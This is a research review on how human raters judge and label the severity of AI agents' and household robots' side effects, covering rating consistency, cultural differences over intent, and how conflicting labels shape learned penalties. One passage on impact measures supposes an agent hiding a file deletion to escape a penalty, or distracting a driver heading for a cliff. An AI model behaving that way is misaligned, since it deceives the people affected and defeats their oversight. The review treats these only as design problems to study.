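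The choice of scale made little difference to how well the students agreed. The intraclass correlation for the average of all 12 students' ratings was 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, 0.941 on 0–10 and 0.953 on 0–100, which implies about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single rater. Agreement was slightly lower on the 0–10 scale mostly because of the six men, whose correlation was 0.836 on that scale and 0.904 on 0–5, while the six women's hardly changed. A couple of unusual raters could produce this pattern, so it is not a reason to avoid 10-point scales. Even with good agreement on each scale, individuals may not have given matching scores on all three, since the whole group could become stricter or more lenient from one scale to another.

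The researchers did compare each model's scores across the scales for the six language models. Agreement was high for moral choices (an average intraclass correlation of 0.958) and toxic language (0.949), but lower for the quality of chatbot answers to open-ended questions (0.740). The scale therefore seems to matter more when the standard of judgement is vague. If that also applies to severity, a designer who replaces human raters with a model should not change the scale at the same time.

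### The same question a week later

Asking people the same question twice is the most direct way to find out whether they contradict themselves. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Six to eight days later they judged the same dilemmas again, with the characters renamed so that participants would be less likely to remember the stories.

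| Dilemma | Changed their rating at all | Switched sides |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant | 30% | 8% |
| Footbridge | 48% | 10% |
| Baby | 51% | 12% |
| Shark | 55% | 16% |
| Expedition | 55% | 16% |
| Gas | 56% | 20% |
| Average | 49% | 14% |

The switches were large, averaging 3.56 points on the seven-point scale, and 54% of participants switched sides on at least one dilemma. The two columns differ because the rate of inconsistency depends on what counts as a change. Half of the answers moved, but only about one in seven crossed from "should" to "should not". Similarly, a small change in a severity rating affects a robot's route only if it moves the side effect's penalty past the detour's penalty.

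People may change their minds for good reasons. To test whether this explained the switches, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round after another six to eight days. A change of mind based on reasons should usually last, but the odds of switching sides between the second and third rounds were about five times as high for people who had already switched on that dilemma as for those who had not. Participants who said that thought or discussion had changed their mind accounted for only 18.8% of the switches between the first two rounds. People who scored higher on tests of reflective or open-minded thinking were not consistently more likely to change their answers.

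Random slips could explain many of the switches. If everyone has a settled view but gives the opposite answer 7.6% of the time, two answers from the same person will differ 2 × 0.076 × 0.924 = 14% of the time, which matches the average in the table. Slips alone would not explain why the same people kept switching, but weak views could, since people who hold them would probably waver more often. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also consider whether people fail to take imaginary dilemmas seriously enough, in which case judgements in real life may be steadier.

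In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as how many years of life they would gain and how many children depended on them. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the positions of the patients shuffled. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions, which took up to two weeks.

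On average, people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. An earlier study of kidney decisions by Boerstler and colleagues, with fewer than 50 people in each group, found that people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on controversial cases. These percentages may look small because this measure cannot go very high. Someone who tossed a coin each time would depart from their own most common answer about 34% of the time over six answers and 38% over ten. Someone who gives one answer eight times and the other twice has a rate of 20%, but two of their answers picked at random will differ 36% of the time.

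People changed their answers most when the considerations conflicted. They were most consistent when seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when four facts favoured each patient, or when two favoured each and the rest were equal. People who took more facts into account, and those who spent longer answering, were also less consistent, so inconsistency is not simply a sign of carelessness.

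### What this suggests about side effects

No study appears to have asked people to label the same side effects of an AI agent twice, days or weeks apart. The repeat ratings in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments* were about what pictures showed, not whether something was harmful, so the rates above don't estimate how often a severity label would change. Judging a dirty rug involves less moral conflict than choosing between two patients, which should make answers more consistent, but raters may also give it less thought.

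Judgements about close calls are the least stable, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to side effects. Raters should therefore be fairly consistent about a phone in a toaster and less consistent about a car that brakes hard to save time, where they have to weigh a jolt against a delay. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's results also suggest that judgements about moral dilemmas are not unusually unstable. The correlation between first and second ratings was 0.66, well within the range of 0.44 to 0.82 that they list for other tests of moral judgement.

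When people split almost evenly, as they did over hard braking in the survey by Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, each person might give the same answer every time, or most might be unsure and answer differently the next week. Researchers could find out which by repeating a few questions within a session and again some days later, as Keswani and colleagues did.

When a rater's labels change, the labels alone may not show which ones a designer should use. Keswani and colleagues found that many people based their choices on fewer facts as the sessions went on. These people may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the designer should trust their later answers, or they may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, which would make their earlier answers better. A rater who starts by considering the floor, the price and the owner, and ends by considering only whether something broke,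 would give the same answers in either case. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices.

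## Do cultures and individuals differ in how they judge unintended effects?

Two attentive, consistent and fully informed people can still disagree about a side effect because they want different things or have different amounts to lose. People also differ in how far they excuse unintended harm, and their views vary somewhat by society. But most of the variation in people's answers is within societies, so a rater's country doesn't reliably predict their severity labels.

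### Why an effect matters to one person and not to another

In *Reframing Impact*, a series of blog posts, AI safety researcher Alex Turner tried to explain why some events feel like a big deal. His answer, in *Attainable Utility Theory*, is that people in effect ask "How does this change my ability to get what I want?" Attainable utility is his term for how well someone can achieve their goals.

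How people judge an unintended effect depends partly on what they value. Turner imagines robots that care only about pebbles and would see it as a disaster if every pebble turned into a block of volcanic glass. Judgments also depend on where people are. In *Deducing Impact* (Turner, 2019), he points out that a traffic jam is a big deal to commuters who are late and to almost nobody else. Expectations matter too. People who had grown up believing that the sun was about to explode would find it momentous to learn that it wasn't, but the same news means nothing to us.

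Turner calls an event objectively impactful if it would matter to almost anyone in the same position, whatever their goals. A power cut comes close, because everyone in the building loses the lights and the internet. But it matters much more to someone who relies on an electric breathing machine than to someone reading by a window. It also bothers people less if they knew it was coming and charged their phones.

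Judgments about a broken vase are much more personal. When a robot breaks the vase in the shared house described earlier, one resident loses an heirloom and the other loses an ornament they never liked. They agree about what happened, and neither is mistaken about how much it matters to them.

A deleted file is a harder case because its owner may not know it is gone. Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of a report on Monday and the owner looks for it on Friday. Her ability to finish her work fell on Monday, but she doesn't notice until Friday, so she might label the agent's Monday session "none" at first and "severe" later.

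An agent that protected only people's beliefs about how well they were doing could avoid a penalty by hiding the deletion. The commenter johnswentworth raised this problem under *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), a post in the series Turner published under his online name. Turner agreed and added the case of an AI that distracts someone who is about to realize they are driving towards a cliff. But protecting what people really want instead is awkward when their wishes rest on a false belief, as in johnswentworth's example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy.

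Another reader described an event that felt important without changing anyone's prospects. In this example, you learn that a distant planet blew up long ago. Nobody on Earth could have affected it, and the joy and suffering there balanced exactly, so by your own values its loss was neither good nor bad. The reader still felt it was a big deal, but Turner said it would feel to him like learning a fact.

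A rater who watches a clip of a robot smashing somebody else's vase loses nothing, yet may label the damage "severe". Turner's account can explain the label if the rater wants other people's vases to stay intact, but anyone can explain any label by assuming another want. When a reader worried that the claim was tautological, Turner agreed and said he was trying to correct researchers' habit of measuring changes to objects instead of changes to what people could achieve.

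The account is therefore more useful for diagnosing a disagreement than for predicting one. If two informed raters label the same vase differently, a designer can ask whether they differ in their goals, what they stand to lose, or what they expected.

It also leaves out whether the harm was an accident, which affects many people's judgement.

### How far people excuse an accident

The broadest comparison is *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016). The researchers read short stories to 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and the rural Western community of Storozhnitsa.

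Each participant heard four stories, in which a character took another person's bag, hit somebody, poisoned a village well or ate a forbidden food. In one story the character acted on purpose, and in another by accident. The remaining two didn't mention intention, but gave the character either a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the character's reputation, each on a five-point scale. Acting on purpose and having a motive had similar effects on the ratings, so Barrett and colleagues combined them as "high intent" and compared them with the other two.

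Overall, high intent multiplied the odds of a one-point harsher rating by 5. It multiplied them by 20 for theft, 7 for the poisoned well and only 1.5 for the forbidden food, though this last effect was not quite statistically significant. Intention made the most difference in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and had no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. The model's estimates imply that high intent would multiply the odds by 3 to 8 in about two-thirds of societies like these.

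A second set of stories varied the reason one man hit another. Barrett and Saxe (2021) write in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* that every society excused the man at least partly if he was defending himself or had to get past someone to put out a fire. People disagreed much more about honest mistakes. People in Los Angeles almost completely excused a man who put poison in a well because he believed it was safe. In some other societies, people thought he was nearly or exactly as bad as a man who did it knowingly.

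This finding is the most relevant to an AI agent's side effects, because an agent often does damage by acting on a false belief, such as deleting the only copy of a file because it mistook it for a duplicate. If people judge software as they judge other people, some will judge the agent less harshly because it made a mistake, and others will consider only the lost file. However, participants in the study judged only human wrongdoers.

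### Did everyone answer the same question?

Dan Sperber criticized the study in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, on the website Cognition and Culture. He doubts that ideas such as "bad person" and "punishment" are similar enough across cultures to compare the ratings. His main example is Yasawa, where people gave much the same mild rating to every act. They may have thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. The theft story was also about strangers, while nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else. Earlier research there found that villagers consider it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from one another.

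Clark Barrett replied that differences in how people understood the stories might account for some, much or even all of the variation. He defended the decision to publish the data without an explanation for each society. Thom Scott-Phillips then asked how Barrett's concession about understanding fitted with the paper's headline claim that moral judgements themselves vary.

The objection most weakens the result for Yasawa, because a person who always picks the midpoint will show no effect of intention, whatever they privately think. But another study supports a real difference. Barrett and Saxe describe work by McNamara and colleagues in which indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidental harm more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. When the experimenters first drew attention to people's thoughts, the islanders' judgements also changed more than those of the other groups.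 The islanders can evidently take intentions into account, but may not do so by default.

### How much of the variation lies between societies

The model that Barrett and colleagues fitted makes it possible to compare differences between societies with differences inside them. It estimates how much each source contributes to the spread of answers, on a scale of log-odds:

| Source of variation | Variance |
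|---|---|
| Some societies are harsher than others overall | 1.05 |
| Some people are harsher than others in the same society | 0.81 |
| Societies react differently to particular stories | 0.64 |
| Societies give intention different weight | 0.26 |

How harshly people judged in general thus varied almost as much within a society as between societies, even though the sample ranged from Los Angeles to small groups of hunter-gatherers. In this type of model, the leftover variance is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29, and covers everything else, such as a slip or one person's reaction to one story.

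For people judging the same story, the variance between societies is roughly 1.05 + 0.64 = 1.69. The variance within a society is 0.81 + 3.29 = 4.10. Societies therefore account for about 1.69 / 5.79, or 29%, of the variation, and including the different weights for intention would raise this only slightly. If Sperber is right that some groups simply used the scale differently, the share due to moral views is smaller still. (The leftover variance may include inconsistency, so the other 71% is not all settled disagreement between neighbours.)

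Barrett and Saxe use the same study to argue against ranking whole cultures by how much they care about intentions. In their view, people everywhere consider intentions in some situations and ignore them in others. Astuti and Bloch (2015) found in *The causal cognition of wrong doing* that people in Madagascar believe incest brings catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related. Yet Barrett and Saxe report that the same adults consider intentions when someone breaks a neighbour's bucket or kills a neighbour's chicken. An accident calls for an apology and restitution, while a deliberate act leads to a village assembly and punitive damages.

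Liability under American law also sometimes doesn't depend on intentions. The owner of a wild animal is liable for any injury it causes, however careful the owner has been. American adults with no legal training think that accident victims should receive compensation even if nobody meant any harm, and juries add punitive damages for reckless behaviour.

Intentions therefore matter less when people decide how to make up for a loss than when they decide whom to punish. Kupfer (2026) likewise argues in *Mental states* that people pay more attention to what someone was thinking when they assign blame or punishment than when they give praise. This is another reason to ask raters about the damage instead of the agent's behaviour. Raters from different societies should disagree less about the damage, although no study described here has tested this with AI agents.

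Some apparent differences in the weight people give to intentions may be differences in what they stand to lose. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who depend on scarce water may think it reckless to put anything in a shared well. They would then judge someone who accidentally poisoned it harshly because he took a dangerous risk, not because they ignore intentions. Similarly, a person whose only backup is an old hard drive may see any automatic tidying of files as careless.

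### The side-effect effect and the Moral Machine

*Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures* (Robbins, Shepard and Rochat, 2017) also tested the side-effect effect, the tendency to call a bad side effect intentional more often than a good one. It compared eleven groups of adults from eight very different cultures. The effect did not appear in every group, and it was reversed in rural groups in Samoa and Vanuatu, where people more often called the good side effect intentional. These results and the missing effect among Iranian students are a reason not to design an agent as if all raters shared this asymmetry.

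People can also disagree about which part of a person's thinking makes them responsible. In *Effects of Culture and Gender on Judgments of Intent and Responsibility*, Plaks, Fortune and colleagues (2016) distinguished thinking about a broad goal from thinking about the mechanics of an act. When the person was thinking mainly about the broad goal, North Americans held them more responsible than Chinese and South Asian participants did. When the person was thinking mainly about the mechanics, the difference disappeared or reversed.

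A similar difference appeared within one country, between American men and women. Men assigned more responsibility when the broad goal was prominent, and women assigned more when the mechanics of the action were. This difference could affect how raters read an agent's written reasoning, since "tidy the project" describes a broad goal and "delete this folder" describes the mechanics, but Plaks and colleagues studied only human actors.

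The best-known comparison of countries' views on machines is the Moral Machine experiment, published by Awad and colleagues in 2018. It collected about 40 million online decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. People generally preferred to save more lives, and to save humans over animals, but the preference for saving the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The participants were volunteers. Every question forced a choice about who should die, so the answers don't show how people judge minor effects, such as how much a passenger minds a jolt or whether avoiding a scratched door is worth a two-minute detour.

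### Differences among people in the same survey

*Why (Not) Use AI?* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) asked 197 people whether they would use various AI systems and whether developers should build them. One hundred participants judged five systems that would do jobs such as lawyer or telemarketer, and the other 97 judged five that would help with their own health. The survey shows how far personal characteristics predict people's judgements of AI, although its questions were not about what the systems damage.

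The researchers scored each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as −1, and their averages can be converted into the share of people who said yes:

| AI system | Share in favour of building it | Chance that two random respondents agree |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition planner | 93% | 87% |
| IT support specialist | 83% | 72% |
| Medical adviser | 67% | 56% |
| Lawyer | 52% | 50% |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 53% |

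Gender was one of the clearest predictors. With other characteristics held constant, participants who were not men scored the systems that would replace a worker 0.48 lower than men did, which corresponds to an approval rate 24 percentage points lower. People who had often experienced discrimination were also 18 points less favourable to these systems.

A 24-point gap between men and other respondents is large for a survey, but it doesn't help much in predicting what one person thinks. Suppose half the respondents were men, and 71% of the men and 47% of the others approved of a typical system that would replace a worker, which matches the survey's average of 59% for those systems. Two randomly chosen men would agree 59% of the time, two people who were not men 50% of the time, and one person from each group 49% of the time. A designer who trained a separate penalty for each gender would leave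 most of the disagreement in place.

Age had no significant effect on whether people approved, although people aged 25 to 34 and 55 to 64 were more confident than the youngest group about whether they would use a system. *The Dual Process model*, a paper on the side-effect effect, cites research that found the effect across age groups and personality traits. Age may still affect severity labels despite these findings. For example, an older person who is unsteady on their feet may care more than a younger one about a cable that a robot leaves across the floor.

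People who used generative AI more often were more favourable to both kinds of system, by about 7 percentage points for each step on the frequency scale, while people who knew more about AI ethics were less favourable. The first result fits the earlier finding by Mittal and colleagues that users who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious. However, the survey can't show whether using AI makes people more tolerant or whether tolerant people use it more.

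These estimates call for some caution. Mun and colleagues tested many characteristics against several outcomes, so some of their significant results could be due to chance. The groups within their sample of 197 were also small.

The reasons people gave may explain their disagreements better than their characteristics do. Mun and colleagues used a language model to sort the written explanations into those that weighed costs against benefits and those that applied a rule, such as the view that children need human teachers. More than 90% of the explanations for the nutrition planner and the IT specialist weighed costs and benefits, and people disagreed least about these two systems. Explanations that applied a rule were most common for the teacher (30%) and the lawyer (22%).

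A penalty can easily represent the view of someone who weighs harms against benefits, because that person will accept some damage if it saves enough time. Someone who thinks a robot should never read private letters may not accept any such trade. Labeling the side effect "severe" would understate that view if the robot could still read the letters to avoid a long enough detour. Still, few people in the survey ruled out changing their minds. When asked what would reverse their opinion, they most often mentioned how well the system worked, and only about 7% of the answers gave no condition.

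### Owners and bystanders

Developers often pay strangers to label an agent's behaviour, so it matters whether bystanders judge damage the same way the owner would. Turner's account suggests that the owner would usually judge damage more harshly, because the owner bears the loss. In the laundry experiment by Gideoni and colleagues, the difference was in that direction but not significant, and the experiment measured trust rather than severity.

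*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies generally condemned a wrong less if it happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority approved of it. A rater who watches a recording from an unknown house may be lenient for the same reason. This evidence is indirect, because the study was about moral wrongs and side effects such as a scratched table are seldom moral wrongs.

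An owner could also be less bothered than a stranger, because the owner may know that the vase was cheap, while the stranger only hears china breaking. To measure the effect of ownership alone, researchers could give all participants the same clip and the same facts, and tell half of them that the home is theirs. Comparing actual owners with paid raters would also be useful, but it would not separate the effect of ownership from the effect of knowing the house.

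### Household conflicts written by language models

*ROBOT VALUES* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) contains 8,707 household scenes in which a robot cannot satisfy everyone. Each scene has an image and several possible actions, with 59,612 actions in all. In one scene, there is water on the hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot can mop the floor before someone slips or try to comfort her. In another, the robot has to clear a storage area while the owner is absorbed in a box of mementos.

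The dataset covers 64 countries, but language models generated its opinions about what a robot should do. Han and colleagues took details such as age, occupation and country from respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. They then used language models to write the scenes, make up the people in them and assign each person a position for or against each action. They also used a model to infer from these invented reactions which value each action served. They did not ask the survey respondents, or anyone else living in a real household, what the robot should do. Two of the researchers checked samples of the automatic quality control, and one looked through the images for errors.

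The dataset therefore can't show how much people disagree. If the models associate one country with greater concern for privacy, the invented reactions will reflect that association whether or not it's accurate. The models may also make people from the same country react too similarly, which would hide the variation within societies.

The results are more informative about robots' software, which Han and colleagues built the scenes to test. Ten models that can interpret images tended to choose actions that served safety or fitted in with people's routines, and to neglect privacy. When the researchers told each model to prioritize a value that conflicted with its usual choice, it picked a suitable action only 13% to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for picking at random. After training on the dataset, one small model improved from 18% to 78%.

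A household that cares more about privacy than speed might therefore gain little by telling such a robot so. The 78% also measures agreement with labels that a language model wrote, so the trained robot could still misjudge what a real person would count as respecting their privacy. Researchers could test this by showing the scenes to people who live together and asking each person separately what the robot should do. They could build on a 2019 study by Huao Li and colleagues of how people in different cultures perceive domestic robots, from which Han and colleagues took ten of their household norms.

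## What do conflicting labels do to a learned penalty?

When people who share a home want different things from a robot, some of their labels will conflict, but the software still has to produce one penalty. A disputed or mistaken label can change the robot's route, and because the software generalizes from a few features, the change can affect every similar room.

### What each kind of wrong label costs

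In the vase example, a detour has a penalty of 3 and severe damage has a penalty of 10. If the damage would be severe but a rater clicks "none" by mistake, the robot drives through the vase and incurs 10 instead of 3, so the slip costs 7. If a rater clicks "severe" for a vase nobody cares about, the robot makes a pointless detour, and the slip costs 3. The costs change if the detour is longer:

| Correct label | Label the rater gave | Cost if the detour is 3 | Cost if the detour is 7 |
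|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | None | 7 | 3 |
| Severe | Mild | 0 | 3 |
| Mild | None | 2 | 0 |
| Mild | Severe | 0 | 2 |
| None | Mild | 3 | 0 |
| None | Severe | 3 | 7 |

With the short detour, confusing "mild" with "severe" makes no difference, because the robot goes around the vase either way. With the long detour, a false alarm can lead to a greater loss than a missed severe effect. The loss also grows when one wrong label affects many vases. If the only label for vases on hard floors is a mistaken "none", and the robot meets 20 such vases, the total loss is 140.

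Software seldom knows whether a label is right, but it can estimate how likely severe damage is. If the damage is severe with probability p and otherwise harmless, driving through has an expected penalty of 10p. The robot should therefore take the detour when p is above 0.3. The costs of the two mistakes give the same threshold:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 3 / (3 + 7) = 0.3

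*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for yes-or-no decisions in general. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose far more by paying for a fraud than by annoying a customer.

A majority vote sets the threshold at 0.5, which is too high when the detour carries a penalty of 3. Suppose 40 of 100 raters label the vase "severe" (a penalty of 10), the rest label it "none", and 40% is a fair estimate of the chance of severe damage. The majority label is "none", so the robot drives through and incurs an expected penalty of 4 to avoid a penalty of 3. A majority vote can also make the robot too cautious. If the detour penalty is 7 and 60% of raters say "severe", the robot takes the detour to avoid an expected penalty of only 6. A threshold of 0.5 is right only when both mistakes are equally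 bad, which in this example means a detour penalty of 5.

Reweighting the training data can correct the threshold. By Elkan's formula, a classifier that normally acts at 0.5 will act at 0.3 if each "none" label counts as 3/7 of a label. The 60 "none" labels then weigh about 26, less than the 40 "severe" labels. But Elkan found that reweighting has little effect on some standard methods, including decision trees, and recommends estimating the probabilities from the original data and using them to calculate the best decision. Elkan also warns that when all labels but one are rare, the usual way of simplifying a decision tree often leaves a tree that gives every case the common label, so an agent using it would never predict "severe" if that label were rare.

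The type of model can also settle a disagreement between raters, even though they don't see that choice. Given those 60 "none" and 40 "severe" labels, the classifier of Anand and colleagues would normally predict "none". In their 2022 paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues instead trained a regression model, which predicts the penalty as a number. Such a model would predict a penalty of about 4 from the same labels, and the robot would take the detour.

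People who agree on how severe a side effect is can still label it differently. Saisubramanian and colleagues simulated a strict approver, who rejects every action with a side effect, and a lenient one, who rejects only actions with severe side effects. The software gave every rejected action the maximum penalty, so an agent taught by the strict approver could not tell mild effects from severe ones. An agent taught by the lenient approver never learned about mild effects.

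Suppose a strict person and a lenient person both think that breaking a certain vase is a mild side effect. The strict person rejects the action, which gives it a penalty of 10, and the lenient person accepts it, which gives it 0. The average, 5, happens to be the correct penalty for a mild effect. But the same two labels could come from one person who thinks the damage is severe and another who thinks it doesn't matter.

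### How adaptive feedback selection chooses its questions

Anand and colleagues call their system for switching between feedback formats adaptive feedback selection. The software first groups similar states into clusters. In each round it asks about at least one state from every cluster, and it asks more about clusters where people's answers differed most from its predictions. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

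gap = Σ p(label) × log[p(label) / q(label)]

In this formula, p is the share of actions in a state that have each label according to people's answers, and q is the share the model predicted. For example, if the model predicts that all four actions in a state are safe and a person then rejects one, p is 75% "none" and 25% "severe", while q is 100% "none". Taken literally, the formula then divides by zero, so the software presumably replaces zeros with a small number. Because the formula compares shares, it can miss an error. If the person rejects only a left turn and the model predicted harm only from a right turn, the shares match and the gap is zero.

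The software then chooses a format. In the 2024 version, Anand and colleagues scored each format f as follows:

score(f) = P(f) / [V(f) × C(f)] + √[log t / (n(f) + ε)]

P(f) is the chance that the person will answer in that format, and C(f) is the effort it takes. V(f) is the gap between the answers and the model's predictions after retraining. The last term gives more weight to formats the robot has seldom used. In that term, t is the current round number, n(f) is the number of answers so far in that format, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The robot stops asking when it reaches its limit on questions or the overall gap is small enough.

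This relies on the stated assumption that people's answers are accurate. If they are, a gap between the model's predictions and those answers means the model still has something to learn, but if raters contradict each other, the gap can persist however well the model learns. Suppose half of a household labels a broken vase on carpet "none" and the other half "severe". About half of the new answers will differ from any single prediction, so the robot may keep asking about vases on carpets and neglect other things.

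Asking more questions about a disputed case would be useful if the software recorded the dispute, but it can store only one label for each action in each state. The simulated tests could not reveal this problem because the simulated person chose at random among the safe actions whenever there were any.

### Thirty people and a robot arm

Anand and colleagues tested the whole method with the same 30 people, aged 18 to 72, who had rated the workload of the feedback formats. The robot arm had to deliver a plush toy and a rigid white box to separate bins without hitting the objects in between, some of which were fragile. Each participant trained the robot in four ways, in varying order, and then watched what it had learned.

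| How the robot chose its questions | Mean penalty (standard error) | Workload, 1 to 7 | Perceived competence, 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive choice of states and formats | 3.83 (1.21) | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| An earlier method that estimates how reliably the person answers in each format | 5.00 (0.00) | 2.64 | 6.68 |
| Adaptive choice of states, demonstrations only | 10.50 (0.37) | 2.56 | 5.88 |
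| Random states, adaptive choice of formats | 11.55 (1.57) | 2.26 | 5.88 |

The full method clearly did better than the two restricted versions, so choosing both states and formats seems to help. Its lead over the earlier method is much less certain, because the difference is 1.17, about one standard error, and Anand and colleagues report no significance test for the penalties. The earlier method's standard error was 0.00, which implies that it led to the same penalty whoever trained the robot. In the simulations, one mild side effect carried a penalty of 5, so the robot probably had the same minor collision every time.

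The experimenters decided in advance how bad each collision was. Hitting a fragile object was mild if the robot was carrying the toy and severe if it was carrying the box. Hitting a sturdy object while carrying the box was mild, and everything else was safe. Participants gave feedback through approval, correction, ranking and demonstration, none of which let them say how severe a collision was, so disagreement about whether a collision was mild or severe could not affect what the robot learned.

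Disagreement about whether a collision mattered could affect the score. Someone might approve a collision because they think a plush toy can't hurt a glass vase. The robot would then learn to brush past the vase, and the researchers would count a mild collision against it even though it had done what that person wanted. After a pilot study, the researchers added examples of safe and harmful behaviour, which probably made such disagreements rarer. The results therefore show that people can teach a robot a standard they have been given, but leave open whether the method works when people use their own standards.

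Participants rated how well the robot's choice of states matched their own view of which states were important, and the full method averaged 3.14 out of 7. Its choice of formats averaged 3.79. Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, although Anand and colleagues take them as a sign that the questions suited people.

The researchers warn that biased feedback could mislead the robot into causing side effects, and they leave open how to detect and correct the bias.

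### Asking what the robot may change

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an older approach, in which a robot asks the user whether a change is allowed rather than how severe it is. The robot sorts the features of its surroundings into free to change, locked, and unknown, and treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

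In the main example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Two others involve moving a box and opening a door, and a longer one involves only opening the door. The robot works out which features could affect its choice of route, so it never asks about a box that no good route would disturb. It can ask one question about a limited number of features. For each possible question, it calculates the most it could lose by not asking the best alternative, then asks the question for which that loss is smallest.

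That robot starts with at least one route known to be safe. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers a robot that starts with none. It asks the user about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe route or proves that there isn't one. Suppose there are two routes, which both cross the hall carpet, and then one crosses a rug and the other a mat. If there is a 50% chance that the user allows dirt on the carpet, and a 60% chance for each of the other two, the robot should ask about the carpet first, and it will need 1.7 questions on average.

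Both methods accept every answer as final, so one mistake can decide the outcome. If the user mistakenly forbids dirtying the carpet, the robot stops after one question and reports that no safe policy exists. If the user mistakenly permits it, the robot dirties the carpet. Suppose the robot is allowed to dirty all three floor coverings, but each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. The robot would give up unnecessarily 10.9% of the time.

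Until a robot asks, treating unknown features as locked protects people as if any damage were infinitely bad. But a single "yes" removes all of that protection. Users also can't give an answer in between, so someone who would accept a little dirt to save ten minutes still has to choose between "free" and "locked".

Accurate answers can lead to a bad result when they come from different people. Suppose Ana would let the robot open the door but not move the box, and Ben would let it move the box but not open the door. If the robot asks Ana about the door and Ben about the box, both say yes. It then takes a route that involves doing both, which each of them would have forbidden. Zhang and colleagues leave the case of robots with several users to future work.

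### Learners that expect some wrong answers

Other methods assume from the start that people sometimes give the wrong answer. The usual model is a noisily rational rater, who tends to choose the better option but makes more mistakes when the options are close. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, set out the standard formula, which in simplified form is:

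P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (R_A − R_B)))

R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two options, and b measures how reliable the rater is. When b is 0, the rater chooses at random, and as b grows, the rater chooses the better option more often. Suppose b is 0.5 and a rater compares a detour that loses 3 points with breaking a vase. If the damage is severe, the options are 7 points apart and the rater prefers the detour 97% of the time. If it is mild, they are 2 points apart and the rater prefers the detour 73% of the time. This fits the evidence that people are least consistent about close calls. The software looks for the penalties that make all the recorded answers most likely, so a few mistakes among many careful answers have little effect.

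Dandekar and colleagues argue that this model leaves out what raters believe about the agent. A rater may approve of a car driving beside a cliff because it looks well controlled, although the trained car will be clumsier. Similarly, two people who value a vase equally can disagree about whether a robot should squeeze past it, because one thinks the robot is more likely to knock it over.

Under simplified conditions, one mistaken belief provably lowers the agent's expected total reward by at most δ/(1 − γ), where δ is the error in the rater's estimate of an action's value and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.95, an error of 1 point can lower the expected total by 20 points in the worst case.

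Another simulation used an agent that sometimes moved at random near a cliff, and raters who held different beliefs about how often this happened. When the agent never moved at random, it earned an average of 7.92 points if its raters knew this, and 3.47 if they thought it moved at random half the time. Raters with accurate beliefs produced the best result at three of the four levels of randomness. When the agent moved at random 10% of the time, raters who wrongly believed it never did so produced a better result.

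An experiment found that people's beliefs affect their answers. Before comparing pairs of driving videos, some participants saw the car drive well, some saw it crash, and others saw neither. The analysis included 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident about. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from those who had seen neither. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical examples of what the agent currently does, including its failures.

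Some wrong labels may be deliberate. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, studied an agent that receives one comparison per attempt at its task while an adversary reverses up to C of the answers. A wrong answer does most damage in an unfamiliar situation, where few other answers can correct it, so their method gives such answers less weight. Leaving out logarithmic factors and smaller terms, their bound on the agent's total loss over K attempts is:

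(d/κ) × √(K/α) + dC/(κα)

Here d is the number of features, and κ reflects how strongly answers respond to differences in reward. The agent tries to do well in the worst fraction α of outcomes. Focusing on the worst 10% instead of the average lowers α from 1 to 0.1, which makes the first term, for ordinary uncertainty, about three times as large and the second, for reversed answers, ten times as large. Wrong labels may therefore matter most to a designer who wants to prevent rare, severe side effects.

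This protection suits a small number of bad answers. If 40% of answers conflict with the majority and the software counts them all as reversed, C grows in proportion to K, and the bound no longer guarantees that the agent improves. Giving less weight to unfamiliar situations could also disadvantage someone with unusual needs, such as a wheelchair user who is the only rater to object to a cable across the floor.

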